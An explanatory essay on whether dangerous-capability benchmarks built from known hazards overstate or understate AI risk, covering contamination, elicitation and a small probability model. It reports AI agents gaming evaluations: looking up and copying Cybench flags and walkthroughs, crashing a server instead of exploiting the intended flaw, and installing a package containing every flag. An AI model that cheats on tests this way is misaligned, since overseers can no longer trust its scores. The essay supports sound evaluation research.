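# Do benchmarks built from known examples overstate or understate an AI model's dangerous capabilities?

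## What known-example benchmarks test and how they can mislead

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological or chemical weapon. Most of these evaluations rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that testers give to each model in the same way. The tasks usually come from documented hazards, such as publicly recorded software flaws, puzzles from past hacking competitions and laboratory methods from published papers. Scores on these known-example benchmarks can overstate the danger when a model remembers or looks up a published answer. They can also understate it, because a model may be able to cause harm in a way the benchmark doesn't test.

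The direction of the error matters because developers act on the results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several AI companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, which describe how they will manage risks as their models improve. These frameworks typically set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. If a score overstates a model's capabilities, a company may restrict a model that adds little danger, and biologists and security engineers lose a useful tool. A company may also release a model with safeguards that are too weak because the score understates its capabilities.

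### Four test formats

NIST, the US standards institute, describes AI evaluations as combining tasks that correspond to real-world problems with automatic grading. Four formats recur in tests of cyber and biological capability, and they differ considerably in how much a model has to do.

The simplest benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, contains 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four possible answers. They cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants first wrote threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take, and then wrote questions about the knowledge those steps require. For a cyberattack, the steps run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after the break-in. At least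 two experts from different organisations checked each question. A harmless question in the same format would be "Which part of a cell produces most of its chemical energy, the nucleus, the mitochondrion, the ribosome or the outer membrane?" A model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of such questions right.

Capture-the-flag puzzles, or CTFs, test what a model can do as well as what it knows. The player has to find a weakness in a small computer system and use it to recover a hidden string of text, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 puzzles from four competitions and gave them to AI agents, which are models with software that lets them run commands and read the results. In one puzzle, a login page requires a password and several one-time codes. The agent is given the site's source code, which contains two mistakes, and if it spots both it can get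 past the login and read the flag. A program then checks the submitted string against the correct one. The fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the easiest puzzle and almost 25 hours for the hardest.

Benchmarks that ask an agent to reproduce disclosed vulnerabilities use real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 past bugs from 188 open-source projects. Google's automated bug-finding service had discovered all of them, and the projects had since fixed them. The agent receives the code from before the fix and a short description of the bug, typically about two dozen words, and must write an input that triggers the bug. The attempt succeeds only if the input crashes the old version and does not crash the fixed one. In one case, the description said that an image program mishandled files with a section that was too short. The agent searched the code, found a sample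 image and altered it, and its second attempt crashed the program.

In biology, the closest counterpart is the troubleshooting question. *LABBench2* (2026) describes ProtocolQA, a test whose builders introduce an error into a laboratory protocol and ask the model to fix it. A harmless example could change the temperature in a recipe for growing baker's yeast from 30 to 80 degrees Celsius and ask why nothing grew. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) lists two similar tests: BioLP-bench, in which the model has to identify the step that contains the mistake, and TroubleshootingBench, which uses error scenarios created by experts. The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to hazardous work. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts developed and reviewed its 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

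### Why testers use documented hazards

One reason to build benchmarks from known examples is that someone already knows the answer. Wang and colleagues chose reproduction as their main task partly because they could check whether the agent succeeded by running the program. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every puzzle so that no failure could be due to an unsolvable puzzle. If testers instead asked a model for a new attack, an expert would have to judge each proposal, and for a biological weapon the only conclusive check would be to build it.

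Fixed tasks also make scores comparable, because different models face the same problems. When the tasks come from human competitions, models can be compared with people too. Without hints, the best models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 could solve only puzzles that the fastest human team had solved within 11 minutes.

Publishing a benchmark can itself create risk. Li and colleagues feared that a public collection of sensitive questions would help attackers, so they wrote questions about a precursor of the hazard, a neighbouring topic or one component. Two further experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. The public questions seem to be a reasonably good stand-in for the sensitive ones. The team tested two models on 122 biology questions it had removed as too sensitive to publish, and the models' accuracy was similar to that on the public set. Wang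 and colleagues took a comparable precaution by including only bugs whose fixes were at least three months old.

### How a score can come out too high

All of these advantages depend on a known answer, which a model may obtain. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare this to an exam in which two students score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having seen the answer key. AI models are harder to examine than students because outsiders usually cannot inspect the models' training data.

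Training contamination occurs when a model's training data include a test's tasks or answers. It can lead to recall, in which the model solves a task by remembering the published answer, but a model can also train on an answer and retain nothing of it. To limit both, testers use tasks published after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data include little or no material. Nearly half the puzzles in Cybench appeared after December 2023, the cutoff for all but one of the eight models in the original study. A task is fresh if its answer was not public when the model was trained or tested.

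Keeping a test's questions secret gives only limited protection. Angulo and colleagues point out that if the test's writers worked from public documents, the model may have read those documents too. They consider this problem endemic in expert fields such as cybersecurity, where the correct answer usually has to be public before anyone can use it in a test.

A model can also find the answer during the test, for example by searching the web. A knowledge cutoff does not prevent this solution lookup. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched records of past tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates AI models, and found agents that had gone online for walkthroughs and flags to Cybench puzzles. An agent that copies a flag from a web page earns the same point as one that broke into the system. Hamin and Edelman call this "solution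 contamination" and separate it from grader gaming, in which a model exploits a fault in the scoring. For instance, some agents that were supposed to exploit a particular flaw instead overwhelmed a server until it crashed.

Even when every answer is honest, a benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates one model from another. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination speeds up saturation because scores then rise faster than the underlying skill. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, models had outgrown many of the public cybersecurity tests by mid-2026.

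### How a score can come out too low

A benchmark can also understate a model's dangerous capabilities by omitting some ways of causing the harm. If a model could follow one of these unlisted routes, it would get no credit for it.

While trying to reproduce old bugs in CyberGym, agents wrote 759 inputs that crashed the fixed version of a program as well as the old one. Wang and colleagues later found that 35 of these inputs still crashed the newest version of the software, and that those crashes came from nine separate vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day, because the software's maintainers do not know of it and have had no days to fix it. CyberGym's scoring rule counted all 759 inputs as failures, including those that exposed zero-days, although a zero-day is generally worth more to an attacker than an old bug.

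The flaws that benchmarks do list are closer to N-days, which are publicly disclosed vulnerabilities that many systems have not yet patched. N-days are dangerous too. An attacker can study a vendor's patch and then attack the machines that still lack it, and one CyberGym setting imitates this by showing the agent the fix.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, and that evaluators are very likely to overlook some of the ways an attacker could use the model. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Their claim about the upper bound is hard to dispute. The lower bound is less secure than they suggest, at least for known examples. If an agent copied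 the flag from a website, its success does not establish that it can break into anything.

### WMDP's own account of its limits

In 2024, Li and colleagues acknowledged two problems with their own benchmark. They wrote that memorised facts "may be particularly over-represented" in the biology questions, since many of these came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. They also thought a model that had memorised the key concepts might do as well on a given question as one that understood them. To address this, they suggested using questions from papers published after a model's training cutoff, or questions whose answers are hard to find by searching.

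The WMDP paper describes its benchmark as static and says it "cannot anticipate the evolving landscape of cyber and biological risks". It warns in particular about unlearning, a technique for removing hazardous knowledge from a model, which the benchmark was partly meant to support. A developer who removed the knowledge that WMDP covers, and then saw the score fall, might have a false sense of safety.

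This is slightly at odds with another statement in the same paper. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but that one with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The conclusion about low scores holds only for knowledge the questions cover, and a threat that emerged after 2024 could require knowledge that none of the 3,668 questions tests.

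### Three things a score may measure

Whether a score is wrong depends on what someone takes it to measure. Suppose an agent reproduces 20 of 100 old software bugs. The most modest reading is that it can trigger about a fifth of these particular bugs. A bolder reading is that it would do about as well on new tasks of the same kind, such as bugs that become public next month. The boldest is that the result indicates how much harm the agent could do by any means, including attacks very different from those in the test.

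If the score is only about the listed hazards, recall need not be an error. A model that remembers how to exploit a disclosed bug can exploit it on an unpatched machine. Angulo and colleagues similarly say that earlier access to an answer counts as contamination only if it lets the model reach the score without the ability that the score is supposed to show. But a benchmark that tests the model alone does not measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. If the attacker could have found the same instructions with a search engine, the uplift is small.

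If a model remembers or looks up published answers, its benchmark score overstates how well it would do on new tasks, which have no published answers. If it does neither, estimating its performance on new tasks from its score is ordinary statistics. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set, and say we can expect a similar result on other questions from that set. But they add that real attacks are not drawn from any such set.

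That is why the ability to cause harm by any route is much harder to infer. Nobody has a complete list of routes to sample from, so a score will understate the danger if the model can use an unlisted route. A high score can also overstate the danger, even when the model has used no published answer, because the tasks are simpler than real attacks. Zhang and colleagues note that a CTF typically tests a single skill in a self-contained setting, while a real intrusion may require the attacker to chain several vulnerabilities together. Yet a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold needs to know whether it can cause harm by any route.

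## The arguments for each error and how the two combine

Some researchers argue that these benchmarks overstate a model's dangerous capabilities, mostly because attackers need more than the knowledge a test checks, while others argue that they understate them, mostly because evaluators can test only the attacks they think of. Both arguments can be right about the same model, and a small calculation shows roughly when each error is larger.

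### Why scores may overstate the danger

Published answers leak into training data. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin et al., 2026) cites an earlier analysis that found a solution-leakage rate of about 14% for a leading model on InterCode-CTF, an older set of hacking puzzles. The paper adds that using puzzles from after a model's knowledge cutoff only delays the problem, because each new generation has a later cutoff. For example, a model trained in 2026 may well have been trained on the solution to a puzzle published in 2024, which was new to models whose training data ended in 2023.

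Even a question that is new to the model can overstate the danger if it tests only knowledge. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the public evidence on whether AI makes biological attacks more likely. It describes an attack as a chain that runs from an intention and an idea, through producing and testing a biological agent, to its release. Language models mainly help people gather information, which is an early step. The later steps require equipment, materials and laboratory experience, and the review cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access.

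Peppin and colleagues also asked what a model offers beyond what is available on the internet. None of the studies they reviewed that made this comparison reported a statistically significant benefit from the model. They concluded that biological harm from AI was a future risk rather than an immediate threat, but that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

The part of their argument about information has since weakened. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes models' help with biological information as large and already saturated. On one version of the Virology Capabilities Test, the leading models scored about 52% and experts about 22%. But the same paper describes models' help with the whole chain as low and uncertain. If that is right, scores on written tests can rise steeply while the chance of a successful attack rises only a little.

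Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), both from Cisco, make a parallel argument about hacking in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They note that a risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and estimates how much damage it will do. A capability test identifies the hazard and gives some information about frequency, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. But whether they adopt the tool also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little expertise and gets past existing defences.

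Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Language models write fluent phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in attacks in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. An industry group recorded a sudden drop that year and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited attacks, although they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools. A test of email writing may even measure the wrong skill, since the researcher Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that scammers deliberately make their messages obviously suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply.

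Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 questions of the kind an attacker might ask an AI assistant during a break-in. The three models they tested complied with at least 90% of the requests, and the better two answered slightly more than half correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate, because this kind of help speeds up known techniques but does not enable a complete novice to carry out a whole attack. Their rating applies to models from 2024, and they wrote that they might become more concerned if anyone could download a much more accurate model with no safety training.

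The dispute has continued over far stronger systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Similar scores cannot settle whether Anthropic exaggerated, because both models could be dangerous.

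### Why scores may understate the danger

Nobody can list all the vulnerabilities in a large program, so Shi and colleagues think it is misleading to grade an agent by the share of known vulnerabilities it finds. That score doesn't measure the share of all vulnerabilities found, and an agent gets no credit for finding a genuine flaw that isn't on the list, as happened in CyberGym. In the open-ended part of their own benchmark, the score depends on how much of a program's code the agent manages to run, and the testers record any bugs separately.

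Most AI safety benchmarks have a similar gap. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them, including tests for bias and toxic language as well as dangerous capabilities. It found that 170 (81%) evaluated only predefined risks that researchers already understood, 33 searched for new instances of a known kind of risk, and only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. The proportions might differ for dangerous-capability tests alone, but multiple-choice questions and reproductions of old bugs clearly belong in the largest group.

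These gaps matter because an attacker needs only one route that works. A benchmark score averages successes and failures, but an attacker can ignore the failures. If an agent could break into 3 of 100 company networks, its score of 3% would look harmless. Yet a criminal who does not care which company to extort could have the agent try all 100 and then extort the three it breaks into.

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that to infer from failed tests that a model is safe, evaluators must assume that they have considered every way the model could cause harm. They must also assume that success at each test task is necessary for success at the dangerous task it represents. A would-be burglar who fails a lock-picking test, for example, could still get into a house through an open window.

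Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify both assumptions for human attackers, provided the evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They are much more pessimistic about AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might notice a route that no human has considered. In their other paper, they give the example of a language model, also trained on genetic data, that spots a biological threat human experts would miss.

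Their third assumption is that evaluators have got the best performance out of the model, a task known as elicitation. When they haven't, the benchmark understates what the model can do, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2. The model at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave it better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

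Testers can also stop too soon. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, measures a model's cyber skill by its horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model's success rate falls below 50%. It found that letting models generate more text during a test meaningfully raised the estimated horizon, so earlier tests with lower text limits had probably underestimated the models. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay criticising developers' own testing, lists more mundane faults, such as withholding a crucial tool or letting the model give up early. A failed test shows only that the evaluators did not get the model to succeed, and an attacker may have more time and better tools.

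### How each side answers the other

The best reply to the biological bottleneck argument is that the bottleneck may be weaker than it looks. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the importance of tacit knowledge, which is skill acquired through practice that is hard to put into words. They examine a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and argue that a language model can describe the elements of such a success in words. They also asked three models from 2024 how to produce a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that existing safety assessments underestimate the risk.

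Their examples show that instructions can contain more of the necessary knowledge than biologists sometimes suppose. They are weaker evidence about what a novice could do, because the explosive was a chemical product rather than a biological one, and the conversations didn't test whether anyone could follow the models' instructions in a laboratory.

For cyberattacks, Lukošiūtė and Swanda raise the main objection to their own view, that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt. A change in technology might suddenly remove a bottleneck, and broad testing would give early warning. They accept that their framework is incomplete, but reply that researchers have limited time and must choose what to study. That is a reasonable defence of setting priorities, but it does not show that a capability with no obvious use today will stay harmless.

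Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give the best reply to the understatement case in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues agree that evaluators cannot test everything, and suggest testing the easiest ways of causing serious harm. In their example, evaluators use capture-the-flag puzzles to test whether a model can raise a person with no technical expertise to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. They compare the model's results with what people at each level can do. If the model cannot manage even the easiest scenarios, it is unlikely to manage harder ones, including those nobody has listed.

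This argument works only if tasks that are easy for people are also easy for models. Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as jagged, meaning a model may do well at one task and badly at another that seems similar. A model could therefore fail the easiest scenario on the list and succeed at a task that evaluators thought was much harder. The argument also no longer applies once a model passes the easy tests.

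Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which evaluators can list from past experience, and novel ones, which they may be unable to foresee. For novel attacks, they propose monitoring how people use the model after release and withdrawing it if necessary, rather than relying on tests built from known examples. They acknowledge that harm might come faster than the developer could respond, and that nobody can effectively withdraw a model whose weights are public. Even the list of conventional attacks may have gaps, because governments keep some methods secret.

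A more general reply, made in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), is that tests may leave relevant behaviour unassessed, but such limits "do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists." Barnett and Thiergart make a related concession that, as long as models do not greatly exceed human ability, a state's own hackers may find it easier to attack directly than to spend months getting a model to show the same skill.

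The two sides therefore disagree on two factual questions: how likely a single attack is to succeed once it has to pass every real-world obstacle, and how many different attacks are available to someone with the model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) partly agrees with each side. It argues that capability tests don't show how likely or severe harm would be, but also that advanced AI could enable new attack strategies.

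### A small model of both errors

Let m be the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model solves by recall, and let p be its chance of solving a fresh task. The model solves a share m from memory and a fraction p of the rest, so its score is

S = m + (1 − m)p.

Now suppose an attacker can use the model to try n routes that the benchmark does not list. Each route works with the same probability p, and the routes are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the chances of the others. A single route fails with probability 1 − p, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one works is therefore

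T = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

S is a share of tasks and T is the chance of at least one success, so they are different kinds of quantity. Comparing them is still useful because people tend to read a score as a rough measure of danger, and T is closer to what they want to know. The table uses illustrative values of m = 0.3 and n = 10.

| Skill on fresh tasks (p) | Benchmark score (S) | Chance that at least one of ten independent routes works (T) | The same chance if all ten succeed or fail together |
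|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31% | 18% | 2% |
| 4% | 33% | 34% | 4% |
| 10% | 37% | 65% | 10% |
| 20% | 44% | 89% | 20% |

With a skill of 2%, the model scores 31% but has an 18% chance of success by an unlisted route, so the score overstates the danger. If its skill is 20% instead, the chance of success rises to 89%, while the score rises only to 44% because so much of it comes from recall. The score then understates the danger.

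The point at which the error changes direction follows from the two formulas. The share of tasks the model fails is 1 − S = (1 − m)(1 − p), and the chance that every route fails is (1 − p)^n. Setting these equal and dividing both by 1 − p gives

(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 1 − m, or p = 1 − (1 − m)^(1/(n − 1)).

For m = 0.3 and n = 10, the model's score overstates the danger until p reaches a crossing point of 0.039, or about 4%. The crossing rises to almost 10% if the model has memorized 60% of the answers. With m back at 0.3, it falls to 0.7% if there are 50 routes. If m is 0.14, to match the leakage rate on InterCode-CTF, the crossing with ten routes is at 1.7%.

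One score can also err in both directions at once. The stronger model's 44% is 24 points above its skill on fresh tasks and 45 points below its chance of success by an unlisted route. If testers clean up the benchmark by replacing every remembered task with a fresh one, the weaker model's score falls from 31% to 2%, while its chance of success by an unlisted route stays at 18%. The new score accurately measures skill on fresh tasks, but anyone who reads it as a measure of danger will now underestimate the danger they previously overestimated.

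### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Whether the routes succeed or fail independently matters most. If they all succeed or fail together, trying ten is no better than trying one, and T = p. The score then exceeds T by m(1 − p), so it overstates the danger whenever the model remembers any answers and its skill is below 100%.

Routes can succeed or fail together because they share a requirement. Every biological route might depend on the same laboratory skill, for example, and every route into a company's network might have to get past the same monitoring system. The truth probably lies between the two extremes. Suppose the ten routes fall into independent groups, and the routes within each group succeed or fail together. The model with 20% skill, which scores 44%, would have a 36% chance of at least one success with two groups and a 49% chance with three. For a fairly capable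 model, a few independent routes are therefore enough for the score to understate the danger.

The result for the weak model holds even if the routes are not independent. The chance that at least one route works cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is ten times 2%, or 20%, still below the score of 31%. Yu and colleagues note that safety engineers routinely allow for dependence between failures when they estimate risk. Most AI safety benchmarks include no such estimate, and 79% of those in the review rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of tests that a model passes or fails.

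Real routes also differ in difficulty, and the chance that at least one works is always at least as high as the chance for the easiest one. If one route had a 50% chance of working and the other nine had none, the average would be 5%, but the attacker would succeed half the time. This supports the view that benchmarks understate dangerous capabilities, since evaluators may not know about the easy route.

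The bottleneck argument, by contrast, suggests that benchmarks overstate danger, because a benchmark task often tests one step whereas a real attack requires several. If each route consists of three independent steps and the model has a 20% chance at each, a route works only 0.8% of the time. Ten such routes give the attacker an 8% chance, far below the score of 44%. T stays below the score until the model's skill on a single step reaches about 45%.

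The number n should count only the routes an attacker could realistically try. A criminal can scan thousands of computers cheaply, while a biological attempt costs money and materials and may attract the police. With only two routes, the crossing is at p = 0.3. Other things being equal, scores are therefore more likely to overstate the danger in biology and to understate it in hacking, though a single very easy biological route would reverse this.

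Poor elicitation changes p itself, and the formula for T is only as accurate as the estimate of p. Suppose evaluators measure a skill of 5%, but attackers with better tools can raise it to 20%. The published score is then about 34%, while the attackers have an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent routes works.

Finally, the formula leaves out recall, although remembered exploits still work on unpatched machines and criminals do a great deal of harm with known methods. Let r be the chance that some remembered method works on the attacker's target. If this is independent of success through the unlisted routes, the chance of success by any means is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p)^n. For the weak model, this equals the score of 31% when r is only about 16%. If r is higher, the score understates the danger, even though much of the score came from memory.

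Whether this counts as danger from the AI depends on the uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it. Even when a search engine would find the same method, a model may save the attacker time or adapt the method to a particular target.

### How statisticians estimate what a sample has missed

The hardest number to estimate is n, because nobody knows how many unlisted routes exist. Statisticians face a similar problem when they have seen only part of a population. Simple frequencies assign a probability of zero to anything that has not yet appeared. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published a better method in 1953, reporting on his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

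The missing mass is the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the Good–Turing estimate of it as the fraction of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and six species appear only once, the estimated chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is 6%. The reasoning treats each of the 100 birds in turn as the last one seen. Six of them would have been new species, because their species do not appear among the other 99.

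*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to AI testing. A developer gives the system randomly chosen tasks one at a time and notes each new kind of failure, such as deleting a database or leaking a password. After every task, the method calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next one will produce a new kind of failure. The developer chooses a tolerance in advance, perhaps 1%, and stops testing when the limit falls below it. The ordinary Good–Turing estimate assumes a fixed sample size, so it could mislead a developer who checked it repeatedly and stopped at a convenient moment. The new method stays valid however often the developer checks.

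The method requires the test tasks to be independent random draws from the tasks the system will meet in use. A second version allows samples that differ from real use in a known way. A hand-picked list of hazards meets neither condition. Experts choose hazards because they are well documented, easy to grade and safe to publish, and nobody knows how likely each real hazard was to be included.

Removing duplicates also makes the Good–Turing estimate uninformative. A benchmark builder who has collected 100 different hazards normally lists each one once. The formula gives a missing mass of 100% whenever every item appears only once, regardless of how many hazards remain.

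Even a proper random sample of ordinary use would give limited reassurance about deliberate attacks. With a missing mass of one in 1,000, about 1,000 in a million sessions would involve a kind of failure that testing did not reveal. An attacker can also search for a rare failure and repeat it, causing far more harm than its frequency in ordinary use would suggest.

Capture–recapture instead estimates how many things there are to find in total. A biologist catches 50 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later she catches 40, of which 10 have marks. Since a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first 50 fish were probably about a quarter of the population, which gives an estimate of 200. The formula is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the overlap.

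The same calculation can estimate how many bugs remain in a program. If one tester finds 20 bugs, another finds 15 and 5 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The testers have found 30 different bugs between them, so about 30 remain. AI models also find some of the same bugs as each other. In *SWE-Test*, five models made 18 detections of 13 distinct bugs.

The estimate holds only if the two searches are independent and every bug is about equally easy to find. Lists of known hazards usually meet neither condition. Two teams that build benchmarks from the same public records will choose many of the same flaws. If the overlap in the example were 10 instead of 5, the estimated total would fall to 30. The testers would then have found 25 different bugs, so only 5 would seem to remain. A flaw that appears in no public record could not get onto either list, so the calculation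 would leave it out.

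## Experiments that separate memory from skill

The previous section used illustrative values for m, the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model solves by recall. Measuring m is hard because outsiders rarely see the training data and a model may not retain what was in it. Researchers therefore compare how a model scores when memory could help and when it could not.

To separate memory from skill, researchers can give the same agents old puzzles, whose solutions are online, and puzzles from a live competition, whose solutions are unpublished. If the agents do better on the old puzzles, memory may be the reason, but the old puzzles may also be easier. Researchers can also compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its knowledge cutoff within a single benchmark. These tasks share a source and format, but usually few date from after the cutoff, and their difficulty may change over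 the years. Developers can also train one version of a model with hazardous text and one without, then give both the same test. The tasks are then identical, but the removed text teaches general methods as well as specific answers, so the version trained without it may lack skill as well as memorized answers.

### Old puzzles against live competitions

Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, entered AI agents in five online hacking competitions in July and August 2025. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two sets of agent software, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Registering the six agents as separate teams would have distorted the rankings, but if they had shared one account, a puzzle that one agent solved would have appeared as solved to the others. They therefore wrote a program that sat between the agents and the competition. It kept a separate record for each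 agent, passed on only the first correct flag for each puzzle and checked later submissions itself.

The same agents also attempted 180 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, a collection from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. In both settings, an agent had up to three attempts at each puzzle and could spend about $3 on each attempt. On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old puzzles and 6.3% of the live ones.

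| Model and agent software | Old puzzles solved | Live puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |

Luck is unlikely to explain the gap. GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA solved 35 of 180 old puzzles and 17 of 176 live ones. If its true success rate were the same on both sets, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The other five combinations also show gaps in the same direction. If the two sets were also equally hard, the earlier formula S = m + (1 − m)p would give an estimate of recall, m. With a score (S) of 14.4% and a skill (p) of 6.3% on fresh puzzles, m is about 9%.

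The live puzzles were probably somewhat harder than the old ones. Lee and colleagues used weights from CTFtime, a website that tracks hacking competitions and weights each one by participation, results and community votes. The old competitions had an average weight of 31.6 and the live ones 39.6. The live competitions varied widely, though. Three had weights of about 25, while SekaiCTF had 55 and UIUCTF had 69. At SekaiCTF, five of the six combinations did not place.

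Each weight also applies to a whole competition, and a prestigious event can include easy puzzles. Comparing the share of human teams that solved each puzzle would be a better check. Lee and colleagues call their evidence suggestive because they could not separate difficulty from contamination. If difficulty explains part of the gap, m is below 9%.

The cause hardly matters for predicting how these agents would do in a new competition, because the old benchmark overstated their performance either way. But the models ranked in the same order on both sets, with GPT-4.1 first, Gemini second and Claude third. A contaminated benchmark may therefore still be useful for comparing models, provided they have all had a similar chance to memorize the answers.

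The size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to current models. All three models in the experiment were weak by the standards of late 2026, and a weak model gains most from memory because it can solve few puzzles without it. The formula puts the gain at m(1 − p), so with m at 9%, a model that solves 80% of fresh puzzles would gain less than 2 points. But newer models may have a higher m, since more walkthroughs appeared before their training cutoffs, so measuring their gain would require a new live test. Such tests are practical, because CTFtime listed 192 online competitions in the first eight months of 2025.

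### Adding web search and forbidding memory

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and ran it on the old puzzles again. Its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 solves to 130 across three models that each attempted 180 puzzles. The logs contained 71 cases of solution lookup. In 63, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other 8 it used a published walkthrough. One agent installed a software package containing every flag, which the benchmark's builders had published, and read the answer from it.

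The 71 lookups outnumber the 62 additional solves, so they could account for the entire increase. Some of the increase may still be legitimate, because an agent could have solved some of the looked-up puzzles anyway and used the web properly on others. Human players also search for techniques during competitions. On one puzzle, the agent searched for general tutorials, analysed the target program and found the weakness itself. D-CIPHER solved the same puzzle without web access.

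The experiment shows how much a public answer can raise a score, but not how often agents look for one unprompted, because Lee and colleagues instructed the agent to begin every puzzle with a web search. Logs from government tests, in which nobody gave such an instruction for research purposes, are better evidence of unprompted searching. The result also doesn't measure recall, since an agent that can find a flag online doesn't need to remember it.

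To test recall, Lee and colleagues added an instruction to the ordinary version of D-CIPHER, telling the agent "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and to rely on its own reasoning. They ran this test only with GPT-4.1 and Gemini because Anthropic had retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together, the two models solved 49 of 360 puzzles (13.6%) without the instruction and 35 (9.7%) with it.

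Without the instruction, the same two models running D-CIPHER solved 13.6% of the old puzzles and 5.4% of the live ones, a gap of 8.2 points. The instruction removed 3.9 of those points, so recall explains about half of the gap if the whole drop is due to recall. The rest could come from harder live puzzles or from memory that the instruction failed to suppress. A language model cannot turn off what it learned in training, and it may not be able to distinguish an idea from a particular walkthrough from one based on general knowledge.

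The instruction could also have suppressed legitimate work. Read literally, a ban on "any pre-trained knowledge" covers everything the model knows about cryptography and programming. The model might therefore have avoided standard techniques it learned in training, or given up earlier. Lee and colleagues intended the agent to keep using normal security knowledge, but did not write that into the instruction. They could have checked for this problem by giving the same instruction during the live competitions, which had no published solutions to remember. Any drop in performance there would have shown that the instruction itself impaired the agent.

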